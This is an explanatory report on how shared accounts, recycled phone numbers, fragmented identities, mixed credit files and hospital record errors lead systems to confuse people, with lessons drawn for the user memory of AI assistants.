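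Many services keep a single profile for a shared account. Verstrepen and Goethals described two problems with this in 2015: one member can dominate the recommendations, or the recommendations can suit each member only slightly. Both problems can arise in a common type of recommender that scores a new film by adding up its similarity to everything in the account's history.

Suppose Mara has watched five romances and Jonas five war films. A new romance has a similarity of 0.8 to each of her films and none to his, so its total score is 4.0. A new war film, with the similarities reversed, also scores 4.0. A bland comedy with a similarity of 0.45 to all ten films scores 4.5 and ranks first, although neither would have picked it. If their shared history instead holds eight romances and two war films, the romance scores 6.4, the comedy still 4.5 and the war film only 1.6, so Jonas gets nothing he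 likes.

A recommender can avoid both results by scoring each film only against the part of the history it most resembles. The romance and the war film then score equally, and the comedy scores lower. But a single unrelated item, such as a present for a nephew, can produce its own recommendations.

Verstrepen and Goethals proposed a way to handle shared accounts when a service knows only what an account has watched or bought, without ratings or times. They tested it on accounts that each combined two randomly chosen users, according to Jing, Lian and Wang (2025), in *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts*. Such methods probably perform better on random pairs than they would in real homes, judging by the gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

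Jing and colleagues show that shared accounts can also worsen recommendations for people who don't share. If many fathers and sons use the same accounts, a recommender learns to associate science fiction with cartoons, and it may suggest cartoons to a man who lives alone. They measured this by training a recommender twice, once with single-user accounts only and once after mixing the histories of some users, and testing both versions on the same unmixed accounts. Mixing made recommendations 36–40% worse for clothing, 18–20% worse for beauty products and 11–16% worse for short videos.

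The researchers made this a harsh test by turning half of the accounts into shared ones and deliberately creating misleading pairs of products. Adding information from product images and descriptions repaired most or all of the damage. An assistant that takes its suggestions from a shop's recommender could spread errors to strangers in this way, but one that only searches a single account's memory would not.

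### Separate profiles

The obvious remedy is to give each person a profile with its own history. People pick their name before starting, so the service doesn't have to infer who is using it. This works as long as they pick the right name.

People who share an account or device often don't switch to their own profiles. Matthews and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which families frequently didn't use the profiles they had set up and meant to use, because switching took too much time and thought. In their own interviews, a family of three had a browser profile for each person, but they sometimes forgot to log out and used each other's. Logging in is even more of a nuisance on a television without a keyboard.

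Song and colleagues note that anyone with the login to a streaming service can open the other members' profiles. The active profile may therefore belong to someone other than the viewer, either because the viewer chose it or because it was already open. When this happens, the service has little evidence of the error, because all the activity is labeled with a person's name.

Couples who share a Claude account could each use a separate project as a makeshift profile, because every project has its own memory, but they would have to open the right one every time. Smart speakers can select a profile by recognizing the user's voice, which removes the need to switch manually, but they can misidentify the person.

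### Which clues carry over to chat

In web search, time of day was a strong clue to whether several people shared a computer. White and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a computer had several users, based on about 70 features of its search history. It was right 86% of the time. A version that used only the time of day of searches was right 83% of the time, mainly because shared computers were active at more varied hours.

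Viewing times can also help separate people who share a television. *User identification for enhancing IP-TV recommendation* (2016) groups an account's viewing hours by what people watch in them, and treats similar groups as one member of the household. Jing and colleagues object that people in a household don't always watch at different times, and that services can rarely check the result because they have no record of who was watching.

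Chat messages have times too, so this clue can also help to show that a chat account has several users. It is much weaker evidence about who wrote a particular message. Mara and Jonas are both at home at nine in the evening, so a message sent then could be from either of them.

What people searched for was more useful than when they searched for estimating how many people used a computer to search. If two topics that rarely interest the same person both turn up on one computer, several people may be using it. But one person may ask a chatbot about a tax form, a rash and a child's homework in one evening, and some of those questions will be on someone else's behalf.

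White and colleagues used the reading level of searches as a measure of style, and it varied more on computers with more users. Reading level may distinguish a child from a parent, but it won't help much with two adults who have similar schooling. Chat messages are usually longer than searches and may reveal more personal habits, such as greetings and punctuation. But they also contain pasted emails and documents, which reflect the style of whoever wrote them.

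In chat, unlike in film ratings, people also describe themselves. White and colleagues counted words such as "husband" and "roommate" only as a hint that several people shared a home, but in a conversation such words can show who is writing. If a message from Mara's account mentions "my wife Mara", the writer is probably Jonas.

Using these clues reduces users' privacy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some people may share an account partly to hide who lives in their household, even if they don't think of it that way. An assistant that infers that two adults and a child share an account has information that nobody chose to give it.

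The clues also build up slowly. Film and search services draw on months of behaviour, while an assistant may decide whether to save a fact after a single message. Jonas's question about running shoes contains no mention of a wife, and Mara could have asked it at the same hour in much the same words.

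## Identifiers that change hands and people with several accounts

Mara and Jonas use one account during the same months. An identifier can also belong to one person for years and then pass to someone else. This often happens with phone numbers because carriers reuse them.

### How often phone numbers change owners

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, requires carriers to wait before giving a disconnected number to a new customer. Its *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019) set the minimum wait at 45 days. The maximum is 90 days for a residential number and a year for a business one. According to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), carriers were holding back 72.3 million disconnected numbers at the end of 2024, 29.1 million of them mobile. If carriers kept to the one-year limit, customers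 gave up at least that many numbers during 2024, including landlines and business lines.

Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, tested how many recycled numbers still lead to an earlier owner's accounts. They opened prepaid accounts with Verizon and T-Mobile, which both let customers browse available numbers online. Carriers receive new numbers in consecutive blocks, so available numbers appear in long runs in a fresh block but are scattered in a used one. To find likely recycled numbers, the researchers kept only groups in which no two available numbers were within ten of each other. They tested all 159 remaining numbers at Verizon and a random 100 of those at T-Mobile.

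The researchers entered 259 phone numbers on the account recovery pages of Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo, and stopped as soon as a page showed whether an account existed. They found that 171 of the numbers (66%) were still linked to an account on at least one site. For 100 of those 171, the account was at Amazon, AOL, PayPal or Yahoo, where some settings let anyone who could receive text messages at the number take over the account. The researchers didn't try to take over any accounts, so they don't know how many attempts would have worked.

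The 66% applies to numbers the researchers sought out because they were probably recycled. They estimated that a Verizon prepaid customer who chose an area code and exchange at random would get a recycled number about 42% of the time. In the Verizon sample, 58% of numbers had a linked account. Together these figures suggest that roughly a quarter of such customers would get a number still linked to a stranger's account.

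Lee and Narayanan also acquired 200 recycled numbers and monitored each for a week. Nineteen received sensitive calls or texts meant for someone else. Six received login codes, and 14 received calls or texts from senders such as pharmacies, hospitals, schools and banks. To protect the earlier owners, the researchers recorded only who sent each message and when, so they had to infer what it was about. They had picked numbers with linked accounts, which probably raised the count, but more messages would probably have arrived after the week ended.

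### What an assistant would inherit

Suppose Mara gives up her phone number, and two months later Lena gets it. If Mara's assistant lets people sign in with a code sent by text, Lena may end up in Mara's account when she tries to open her own. Lee and Narayanan mention a journalist who asked for a login code and landed in the email inbox of an earlier owner of the number.

Lena would find Mara's messages in an old inbox, but in an assistant's account she would also get Mara's user model. The assistant would advise Lena as if she had Mara's nut allergy, and Lena's own questions would then update the model. If Mara still used the account on a laptop where she was signed in, the two strangers would share it without knowing.

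A phone number can lead to misidentification even when nobody uses it to log in. Lee and Narayanan point out that some automated phone lines read out account information when the caller's number matches a customer record. An AI assistant that answers a shop's phone and looks customers up the same way would mistake Lena for Mara.

Lena's own assistant can also learn things about Mara, even on a new account with an empty memory. If Lena lets it read her messages, it will find a pharmacy's reminder about Mara's repeat prescription and may record that Lena takes the medicine. The account and the phone are both Lena's, and the only error is that the pharmacy sent the reminder to the wrong person. Few reminders contain enough detail for the assistant to notice this.

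Email addresses can pass to new owners too. In 2021, Lee and Narayanan reported that Yahoo and Microsoft closed inactive accounts and let new users take the addresses, while Google did not reuse addresses.

A work address such as events@ is a harder case because it is supposed to change hands. Suppose Jonas runs a company's events mailbox with an assistant, and a colleague takes over when he leaves. She needs the assistant to remember the caterer's phone number and the deadline for booking the hall, but not to write in Jonas's style or suggest meetings based on his free evenings. If the assistant stored all of this as facts about "the user", somebody has to go through the memory and separate the facts about the job from the facts about Jonas.

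If Mara sells her tablet without signing out, the buyer's questions go into her history, and the tablet looks the same to the assistant as it did before the sale.

### Checking whether a number has moved

Companies can check US phone numbers against the Reassigned Numbers Database, which the FCC created to reduce unwanted calls to people who had received someone else's old number. Carriers must report when each number was last permanently disconnected. Telnyx's *What is the U.S. Reassigned Numbers Database?* explains that a company submits a number and a date, such as the day the customer agreed to be called. The database returns "yes" if the number has been disconnected since then and so probably has a new owner, "no" if it hasn't been disconnected, and "no data" if the database can't determine this, for example because the date is too early.

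Recent official totals for the size of the database are hard to find. IMS, a company that submits queries for callers, reports on its page *Reassigned Telephone Number Database* that the database held 245 million disconnected numbers after its first 18 months. In that time, the database processed over 150 million queries and helped companies avoid 8.5 million calls or texts to the wrong person, about one for every 18 queries. A later, undated FAQ on IMS's site gives a total of over 361 million numbers, which grows as carriers submit new reports each month.

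An assistant could use such a check only if it stored a date with each phone number. If it last confirmed in January that a number was Mara's, and a query in June returns "yes", it should stop using the number to find her profile until she proves who she is in some other way. A query should usually return "yes" by the time someone else gets the number, because carriers report monthly and have to wait at least 45 days before reassigning it.

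Lee and Narayanan suggested that websites could use the database to check the numbers to which they send login codes, but were unsure whether access would be allowed for this purpose. The database would also miss some changes. If Mara gives her phone and number to her son without cancelling the contract, there is no disconnection to report. The database would not record the sale of a tablet or a new person at the events mailbox either.

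### One person who looks like several

Mara may also have a personal ChatGPT account, another for work, and a browser where she uses ChatGPT without signing in. Unless these are linked, she looks like three users. Most research on this kind of fragmentation comes from advertising, where companies often identify people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone who uses two browsers or deletes their cookies appears as several people.

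Lin and Misra (2020), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, show that this can lead a company to the wrong conclusion about cause and effect, as well as inflate its number of users. In their example, two customers, here called Mara and Jonas, each buy one item. Mara sees two ads and Jonas sees four. Since they buy the same amount, the ads have no visible effect. Now suppose the company can't tell which devices belong to the same person, so it treats their four devices as four customers.

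| Device | Purchases | Ads, if people mostly see them on the laptop | Ads, if people mostly see them on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's laptop | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mara's phone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Jonas's laptop | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Jonas's phone | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the first column of ads, the devices with purchases showed more ads, and a straight line fitted to the four records gives 0.4 extra purchases per ad. In the second column, the devices with purchases showed fewer ads, and the same fit gives −0.4. The customers behaved identically in both cases except for which screen they looked at.

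The general formula starts from a person's total purchases, *y* = *α* + *βx* + noise, where *x* is the number of ads the person sees on all devices, *β* is the effect of each ad and *α* is what the person would buy anyway. For two devices, the expected error in the estimate of *β* is

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / *V*, with

Δ₁ = −*β* Σ [(1 − *λ*) *x*₁² + *λx*₂²]

Δ₂ = *β* Σ *x*₁*x*₂

Δ₃ = *α* Σ (*λ* − ½)(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

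The sums run over people. *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the ads a person sees on each device, *λ* is the probability that the person buys on the first device, and *V* is the sum of squared differences between each device's ad count and the average.

Δ₁ pulls the estimate towards zero, because an ad on one device can lead to a purchase on the other. Δ₂ depends on whether people who see many ads on one device also see many on the other. Δ₃ is the false pattern in the table, which arises when people see more ads on the device where they shop, or on the one where they don't. In the example *β* is 0, so only Δ₃ remains. With *α* = 1 and every purchase on the laptop, the first column gives Δ₃ = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. *V* is 5, so the error is 2/5, or 0.4. Collecting data on more people would not remove this error.

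The error is predictable in the special case where ads are equally common and equally variable on every device, independent between devices, and unrelated to where people buy. If ad counts are measured from their average, the estimate is then *β*/*J* on average, where *J* is the number of devices per person. The company can correct the estimate by multiplying it by *J*.

Lin and Misra took 391,195 customer records from an online retailer, in which a vendor had matched each person's devices, and split them by device. The estimated effect of search ads on visits to the retailer's site rose by 40%, and that of display ads by 88%. Splitting the records also tripled the number of apparent customers, which made the estimates look more precise. The comparison assumes the vendor's matches were correct, which is optimistic given how badly LiveRamp and Kochava did when pollsters checked their links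 against voter records.

### Experiments that split a person in two

Companies usually test a new feature by giving it to a random half of their users. *People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) analyses tests that randomise cookies, which identify browsers, instead of people. Suppose everyone uses three browsers, and each browser has an even chance of getting a new reminder feature. Someone using a browser with the feature also has it, on average, on one of their other two browsers. Someone using a browser without it also has it, on average, on one of their other two. The test therefore compares two browsers with one, but the company wants to compare three with none. If every extra browser adds the same benefit, the measured effect is a third of the real one.

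In general, if *μ*(*e*) is the average result per cookie when *e* of a person's *n* cookies have the feature, the test estimates the average of

*μ*(*X* + 1) − *μ*(*X*),

where *X* is the number of the person's other cookies that have it. *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* − 1 trials and probability *p*, the chance that a cookie gets the feature. The effect the company cares about is *μ*(*n*) − *μ*(0). When each extra cookie adds the same amount, the test result is too small by a factor of *n*.

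Facebook data from July 2015 showed that slightly over half of people had more than one cookie within a month, and over 10% had more than ten. Coey and Bailey used these figures to simulate cookie-based tests of two advertising campaigns. The simulated tests showed only 30.4% of the effect that person-based tests would have shown, and needed two to three times as many people to have the same chance of detecting it. The result favored their employer, Facebook, which offered advertisers person-based tests, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

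These tests underestimate the effect as long as each extra exposure helps. Lin and Misra show that randomisation alone doesn't guarantee this, because an experiment may deliver more ads on one device than on another. In their example, people see an average of three ads on the first device and one on the second, and nobody buys without seeing ads. If only a quarter of purchases happen on the first device, their formula gives an estimate of −0.25*β*, so ads that work appear to reduce purchases.

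A company that tests its assistant by account avoids most of the cookie problem, except with people who have several accounts. If Mara gets exercise reminders in her private account but mentions her runs only in her work account, a test would count the reminders as a failure.

Linking only some of a person's accounts can make estimates less accurate. In simulations by Lin and Misra, estimates from partly linked data were often further from the truth than estimates from unlinked data, and sometimes erred in the opposite direction. Lin and Misra propose comparing groups instead, such as everyone of the same age and income in one district, so that all of a person's devices fall into the same group. If the group data are accurate, this removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise. A company can use this method to find out whether reminders work in general without identifying anyone,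 but Mara's assistant can't use it to find out whether they work for Mara.

### What fragmentation costs the user

A correction changes only the profile in which the user makes it. Suppose Mara has imported the same memory summary into her private and work accounts, and both wrongly describe her as a marathon runner. She corrects this in the private account and reasonably assumes the error is fixed. A month later, the assistant suggests a team run in her work account. If she then copies the work account's memory back into the private one, the error may return as a new entry.

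Safety information can go missing in the same way, like the nut allergy that Mara mentioned only to the kitchen speaker. Someone may also describe suicidal thoughts in one account and ask in another how much of a medicine is dangerous, and an assistant that sees only one of the accounts can't connect the two.

Some people separate their accounts on purpose. For example, someone whom a company has banned may be able to open a new account with a different email address. Unless the company connects the two accounts, the new one starts with no history, and whoever reviews a worrying conversation there will not know about conversations on the old account.

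The company can look for a shared phone number, device or payment card, but people who live together share those too. Suppose banned users open 200 of a million new accounts. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 160 banned users and flag about 1,000 other people. Roughly six out of seven flagged accounts would belong to someone the company had never banned. Many of these people would probably be partners and children of banned users, or strangers who had been assigned their old phone numbers. A match is therefore a good reason to review an account, but not to close it automatically.

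Deletion is incomplete for the same reason as correction. If Mara clears the memory of her private account, whatever she told the work account is still there. A company that wants to delete everything about her must first find all her profiles, which may mean asking for more identifying details than it already has. It can't safely rely on her phone number, since Lena might now have it. If Lena asked to download or erase her own history, she could download or erase Mara's.

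Some people are safer if an assistant fails to link their old and new profiles. Lee and Narayanan describe people who change their phone number to escape an abusive partner. If an assistant recognised such a person on a new phone and merged the new profile with the old account, a former partner who still knew the old password could ask it where that person lives now.

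## Merged credit files and patient records

Credit agencies and hospitals kept files on individuals long before AI assistants did. A record in the wrong file can lead to a refused loan or the wrong treatment. Researchers have counted these mistakes and tested ways to prevent them, and courts have decided when a company is liable for them.

### How a credit file gets mixed

In the US, three national agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's loans, card payments and debts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, studied the accuracy of these records for Congress. According to its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), about 200 million people have files, and roughly 30,000 banks, debt collectors and other sources supply records. Each agency tries to keep exactly one file per person.

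The agencies can't rely on US Social Security numbers alone to sort these records, because the number is often missing, since some lenders don't ask for it, and people misremember or mistype it. The agencies therefore accept a record with a different number if the name, address and other details match well enough.

This partial matching keeps a typing error from splitting one person's file in two. It can also put one person's debt in another person's file, creating a *mixed file*. Parents and children with the same name are at particular risk, because they may also have shared an address.

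In *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*, Judge McKee (2010) recounts how James Philbin's credit report came to list a tax debt that belonged to his father. After Philbin complained, the agency corrected the error and added a note that began "Do not confuse with father James Philbin Sr". Two and a half years later, lenders refused him credit several times, and he found the debt in his TransUnion report. After he sued, another lender refused him, and the debt was still there. The note worked much like an owner label, but it was little use to Philbin while the debt stayed in his file.

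### How many credit reports contain errors

For the FTC's study, 1,001 randomly selected people reviewed their reports from all three agencies with a trained helper. If they found an error that could affect their credit score, the helper encouraged them to dispute it through the procedure US law provides. FICO, the company behind a widely used credit score, then calculated how any correction changed the score.

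| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possible error | 262 | 26% |
| An agency changed something in response | 206 | 21% |
| The changes settled everything the person had disputed | 97 | 9.7% |
| The person's credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| The score rose enough to suggest a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5.2% |

The study counted an error as confirmed if the agency changed the report, which can overcount or undercount errors. Agencies delete items that a lender can't verify, and some of those may be true. Some of the 56 people whose disputes led to no change may have been right. Participants mostly disputed information that hurt them, so the study shows little about errors in people's favour. Only 3.9% of those invited took part, although they resembled the others in most respects that affect credit scores.

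None of these figures is the rate of mixed files, because the study counts both a wrong balance reported by a bank and a correct balance filed under the wrong person as errors. The FTC tabulated the items that people disputed as "not mine", but those could include accounts that thieves had opened in their names. Newer national figures are hard to find.

Some of the errors could cause further mixing. Participants disputed 154 personal details, such as former addresses, and the agencies changed 99 of them. These details don't affect a credit score, but agencies use them to match records. If a stranger's old address gets into someone's file, the agency may add the stranger's next debt to that file too.

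People can also lose jobs because of mixed records. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 about the agency's case against HireRight, a company that checks job applicants' backgrounds. The FTC alleged that in numerous cases HireRight had sent employers the wrong person's records. The resulting court order included a $2.6 million penalty, which also covered other failings, such as listing the same offence several times.

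### Matching on a name alone

The FTC's study was not designed to detect errors in which a person's own file is correct but the agency sends a lender information about someone else. Something similar happened to Sandra Cortez in 2005.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US businesses generally may not deal. TransUnion sold lenders an add-on that checked their customers against this list. TransUnion sent only the customer's name to a contractor, even when it also had the customer's birth date, and reported a match whenever the name was similar to one on the list.

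Cortez, who was born in Chicago in 1944, wanted to buy a car in Colorado. She had checked her credit report and knew her score was very good, but the dealer's copy contained eight alerts with the words "input name matches name on the OFAC database". The person in the database was Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Staff told Cortez they would have to call the FBI, and she waited for hours before she left. The dealership let her have the car that evening.

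Cortez couldn't have found the alerts in advance, because TransUnion left them out of the reports it gave to consumers. She complained once by phone and three times in writing. TransUnion replied that her report contained no such alerts, and its policy was never to investigate disputes about them. When she tried to rent a flat in June 2006, the landlord's copy of her report still had the alerts.

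A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2010. TransUnion had argued that it merely passed on a government list, and that "match" meant only a possible match. Judge McKee rejected both arguments. Even if the list was accurate, TransUnion had wrongly suggested that Cortez was on it, and comparing two birth dates would have revealed the mistake.

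The opinion also cites a ruling about a woman described as "involved" in a credit card scam. The description was true, since she was one of the victims, but badly misleading. The marathon entry in Mara's user model is similarly misleading.

TransUnion kept matching on names after the Cortez ruling. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) describes how a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit in 2011 because his name resembled one on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In a ruling that TransUnion (2020) attached to its Supreme Court petition, an appeals court criticised the company for searching only on first and last names. TransUnion could have run more accurate searches, and the court in Cortez had warned it that searching on names alone broke the law.

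A jury awarded the group $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the court held that people can seek damages in federal court only if the violation concretely harmed them. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that 1,853 people could sue over the alert because TransUnion had sent reports containing it to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files but could not sue over it, because no business had received it. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had already decided such conduct deserved a remedy.

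By this reasoning, an unused false entry in an assistant's memory would probably not support a claim for damages in a US federal court, even if storing it broke a rule. The claim would be stronger if the assistant had passed the entry on to an employer or a landlord.

### Duplicates and overlays in hospitals

Hospitals distinguish between *duplicates*, where one patient has two or more records, and *overlays*, where one record holds the information of two patients. Duplicates are a form of fragmentation and overlays a form of contamination. Both can start at registration. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that matching software may fail to find a patient's existing record, so staff create another, or may match the patient to someone else's record.

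Duplicates make up about 5–10% of records in hospital systems, according to research cited in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, and human error at registration causes up to 92% of them. Better linkage can reduce their number. *Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data* (Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of duplicates in South Africa's Western Cape province fell from 16.8% in 2015 to 9.6% in 2020.

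Rates for overlays are much harder to find, probably in part because overlays are harder to notice. Two records with the same name and birth date stand out in a search, but an overlay can look like one patient with a long medical history. iTnews' *Data breaches rise in My Health Record system* reports that Australia's national health record system had 42 data breaches in 2017–18. Officials found seventeen of them by looking for Medicare records that two or more people had used interchangeably. These cases show that overlays occur, but not what share of records they affect.

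In the closest available comparison, a test of England's method for linking hospital records, the method missed true matches far more often than it made false ones. If other hospital systems err in the same direction, overlays are probably much rarer than duplicates. But overlays can be more dangerous. A doctor who sees no allergies listed in a half-empty duplicate may ask the patient about them, while one who reads another patient's test results in an overlay has little reason to question them.

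Staff can also open the wrong patient's record, even when the record itself is accurate. Weatherford and colleagues describe a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because someone had mistakenly opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals knew little about how often doctors ordered drugs or tests for the wrong patient until they searched their computer logs. Columbia University's *Our Impact* notes that voluntary reports had suggested about nine cases a year at an average hospital.

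Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested a way to find more wrong-patient orders. Their *retract-and-reorder* measure looks for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers phoned clinicians soon afterwards to check what had happened. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were orders for the wrong patient.

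Using this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. Because a hospital patient gets dozens of orders, one in 37 inpatients had an order meant for somebody else. If an assistant filed messages under the wrong person at the same rate, a user who sent 2,000 messages a year could expect about one misfiled message a year.

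A later count gave a similar result. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report 11,537 wrong-patient events among 21.4 million orders in 2018, or 54 per 100,000, although they allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation. They also report that clinicians in the original interviews attributed 80.6% of the confirmed errors to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking on a neighbouring name in a list.

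Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click to confirm it. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened, and a third had no extra check. The table compares the results with other measures that hospitals have tried.

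| Measure | Type of study | Change in odds of a wrong-patient event |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the patient's identity | Randomised trial | 16% lower |
| Type the patient's initials, gender and age | Randomised trial | 40% lower |
| Give newborns more distinctive temporary names | Before and after, in one intensive care unit | 36% lower |
| Show the patient's photograph | Comparison of orders with and without a photo, in one children's hospital system | 40% lower |
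| Allow only one open record at a time | Randomised trial | No reduction found |

Typing probably works better than clicking because people can click without reading. Typing forces clinicians to compare the patient they have in mind with the record on the screen, which would help after an interruption. But if 58 orders in 100,000 are wrong and typing prevents 40% of them, clinicians would have to complete the check about 4,300 times to prevent one wrong order.

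The newborn names and photographs make the right patient easier to recognise without adding a step. Hospitals often used temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson", which are easy to confuse. The new names included the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) linked photographs to fewer errors in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*. They adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and settings, but patients with a photo may still have differed from those without one in other ways. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also found fewer errors with photographs, across 2.56 million orders.

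A trial covering 12.1 million orders found no benefit from limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time. US national guidance had recommended the limit in 2016, but Weatherford and colleagues removed it from the revised guide after the trial. Clinicians who were allowed several open records placed most of their orders with only one open, so the trial may have missed a small effect. Some clinicians also got around the limit by using a colleague's login, which creates a new identity problem.

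Studies based on retract-and-reorder count only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes, so they miss orders that reached the wrong patient. Spector and colleagues argue that the corrected near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and are far more common, which makes them useful for testing remedies.

### What carries over to assistants

An assistant could use the same kind of check before doing something hard to reverse. Before placing an order from the kitchen speaker, for example, it could ask whose account to charge and whose shoe size to use. Few people would accept such a question before every message, but the hospital results suggest that when the assistant does ask, it should have the user name the person instead of just tapping "yes". The newborn names also suggest labelling a memory entry "Mara's sister Eva" instead of "sister", which could mean someone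 else once Jonas uses the account.

The check works only if the person answering has the right person in mind. A doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient usually knows whom it was for but chose the wrong record. But when Jonas asked about running shoes, he didn't think about whose account was open. If the assistant had asked for the account holder's initials, he could have typed Mara's to get on with his question. A hospital can also scan a patient's wristband, while a text assistant usually has nothing comparable to check.

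Another lesson from credit files is to use the evidence already available. TransUnion had Cortez's birth date but didn't compare it with the one on the list. Before saving a new entry, an assistant could similarly check it against what it already has, such as a stored note that Mara never runs or a message in her account that mentions "my wife Mara". But people do take up running, so a conflict between two entries is weaker evidence of a mix-up than a conflict between two birth dates.

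When someone disputes a debt, the credit agency can ask the lender who borrowed the money. An assistant usually has no outside source to check a memory entry against, only a chat in which someone typed "I". Credit agencies also search for matches among millions of strangers, whereas an assistant is most likely to mix up people in the same home. Error rates from credit reporting and hospitals therefore can't be used as estimates for assistants.

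People may also be less likely to correct an assistant than a credit report. They have good reason to complain about a stranger's unpaid debt, since it can keep them from getting a loan. If an assistant suggests flat running routes because it has wrongly recorded that Mara likes them, she may just ignore the suggestion. Even people who complained about their credit reports often got only some of the changes they wanted. In the FTC's study, 109 of the 206 participants who obtained a change still had items on their reports that they had disputed.

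### Whether US credit law reaches an assistant's memory

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when they prepare a report, but it doesn't require perfection. McKee explains that courts weigh the harm an error could do against the burden of preventing it, much like choosing a matching threshold. Checking a birth date takes little effort and a false terrorism alert is serious, so TransUnion's failure was easy to judge.

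The act also lets people see and dispute the information in their file. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify, and have procedures to keep deleted errors from coming back. Mara would benefit from all of these protections, especially the procedures for deleted errors, because an assistant that deletes the marathon entry but keeps the old chat might extract it again.

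The act is unlikely to apply to Mara's memory, however, because it covers reports that an agency supplies for decisions such as whether to give someone credit, insurance or a job. A company that uses her memory to plan her holiday isn't helping anyone decide whether to lend her money. The information itself could qualify, since the act's definition includes a person's character, personal characteristics and "mode of living", all of which an assistant might store.

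This could change if the company sold what it knew about her. Mithal described how FTC staff posed as customers of information brokers to see which would sell people's data for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. The FTC warned ten companies that appeared willing, because selling data for these purposes can make a company a credit reporting agency under the act. The same could apply to an assistant company that sold summaries of its users to lenders. Calling the product something else might not exempt the company. TransUnion had decided internally that the act didn't cover its alerts, and its contracts told lenders not to refuse anyone because of an alert alone, but the court still applied the act. It also didn't matter to the court that a contractor stored the list.

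It is harder to say what would happen if Mara asked an agent to apply for a flat and it told the landlord that Jonas's debts were hers. The landlord would use the information to judge her, but it would have come from an agent acting on her behalf.

### What European law adds

The GDPR is much broader because it covers personal data regardless of purpose. It defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person, which would include most of a user model.

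Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. The old chat is an accurate record of what somebody typed into Mara's account, but the assistant uses the marathon entry as a description of Mara when it plans her holidays. The entry is wrong for that purpose, so she can ask the company to correct it.

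Mara can use these rights only if she knows the entry exists. She can request a copy of her data, but she would have to read through it and recognise what isn't hers. Cortez's own credit report looked fine because it left out the alerts that lenders saw. A list of saved memories can be similarly incomplete if the assistant also draws on old chats that aren't in the list.

Jonas has a more difficult problem, because the account is in Mara's name. The marathon and the flat feet are his, and the flat feet are a fact about his health, so he may have rights over the entry too. The GDPR lets a company ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is making a request, and doesn't oblige it to collect extra data just to identify someone. Unless Jonas can show which messages he wrote, the company may be unable to give him his data without also giving him Mara's.

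## Recognising people by voice on a shared assistant

A typed message carries little evidence of who typed it, so Jonas would struggle to prove which questions in Mara's account are his. A spoken request, however, includes a sample of the speaker's voice. An assistant can compare that sample with the voices it has stored and open the speaker's own user model, even if everyone in the kitchen uses one account.

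### From a recording to a profile

The assistant passes the recording through a *speaker encoder*, a neural network trained to tell voices apart. The encoder produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar whenever the same person speaks, whatever they say. Software then compares the new embedding with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the best score passes a threshold, the software links the request to that person. If not, it starts a new profile or treats the speaker as a guest. Speech recognition separately turns the recording into text, which the assistant files under the person the voice comparison picked.

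Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off between missed and false links as matching customer records. Researchers often summarise a system's accuracy by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where it rejects the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one.

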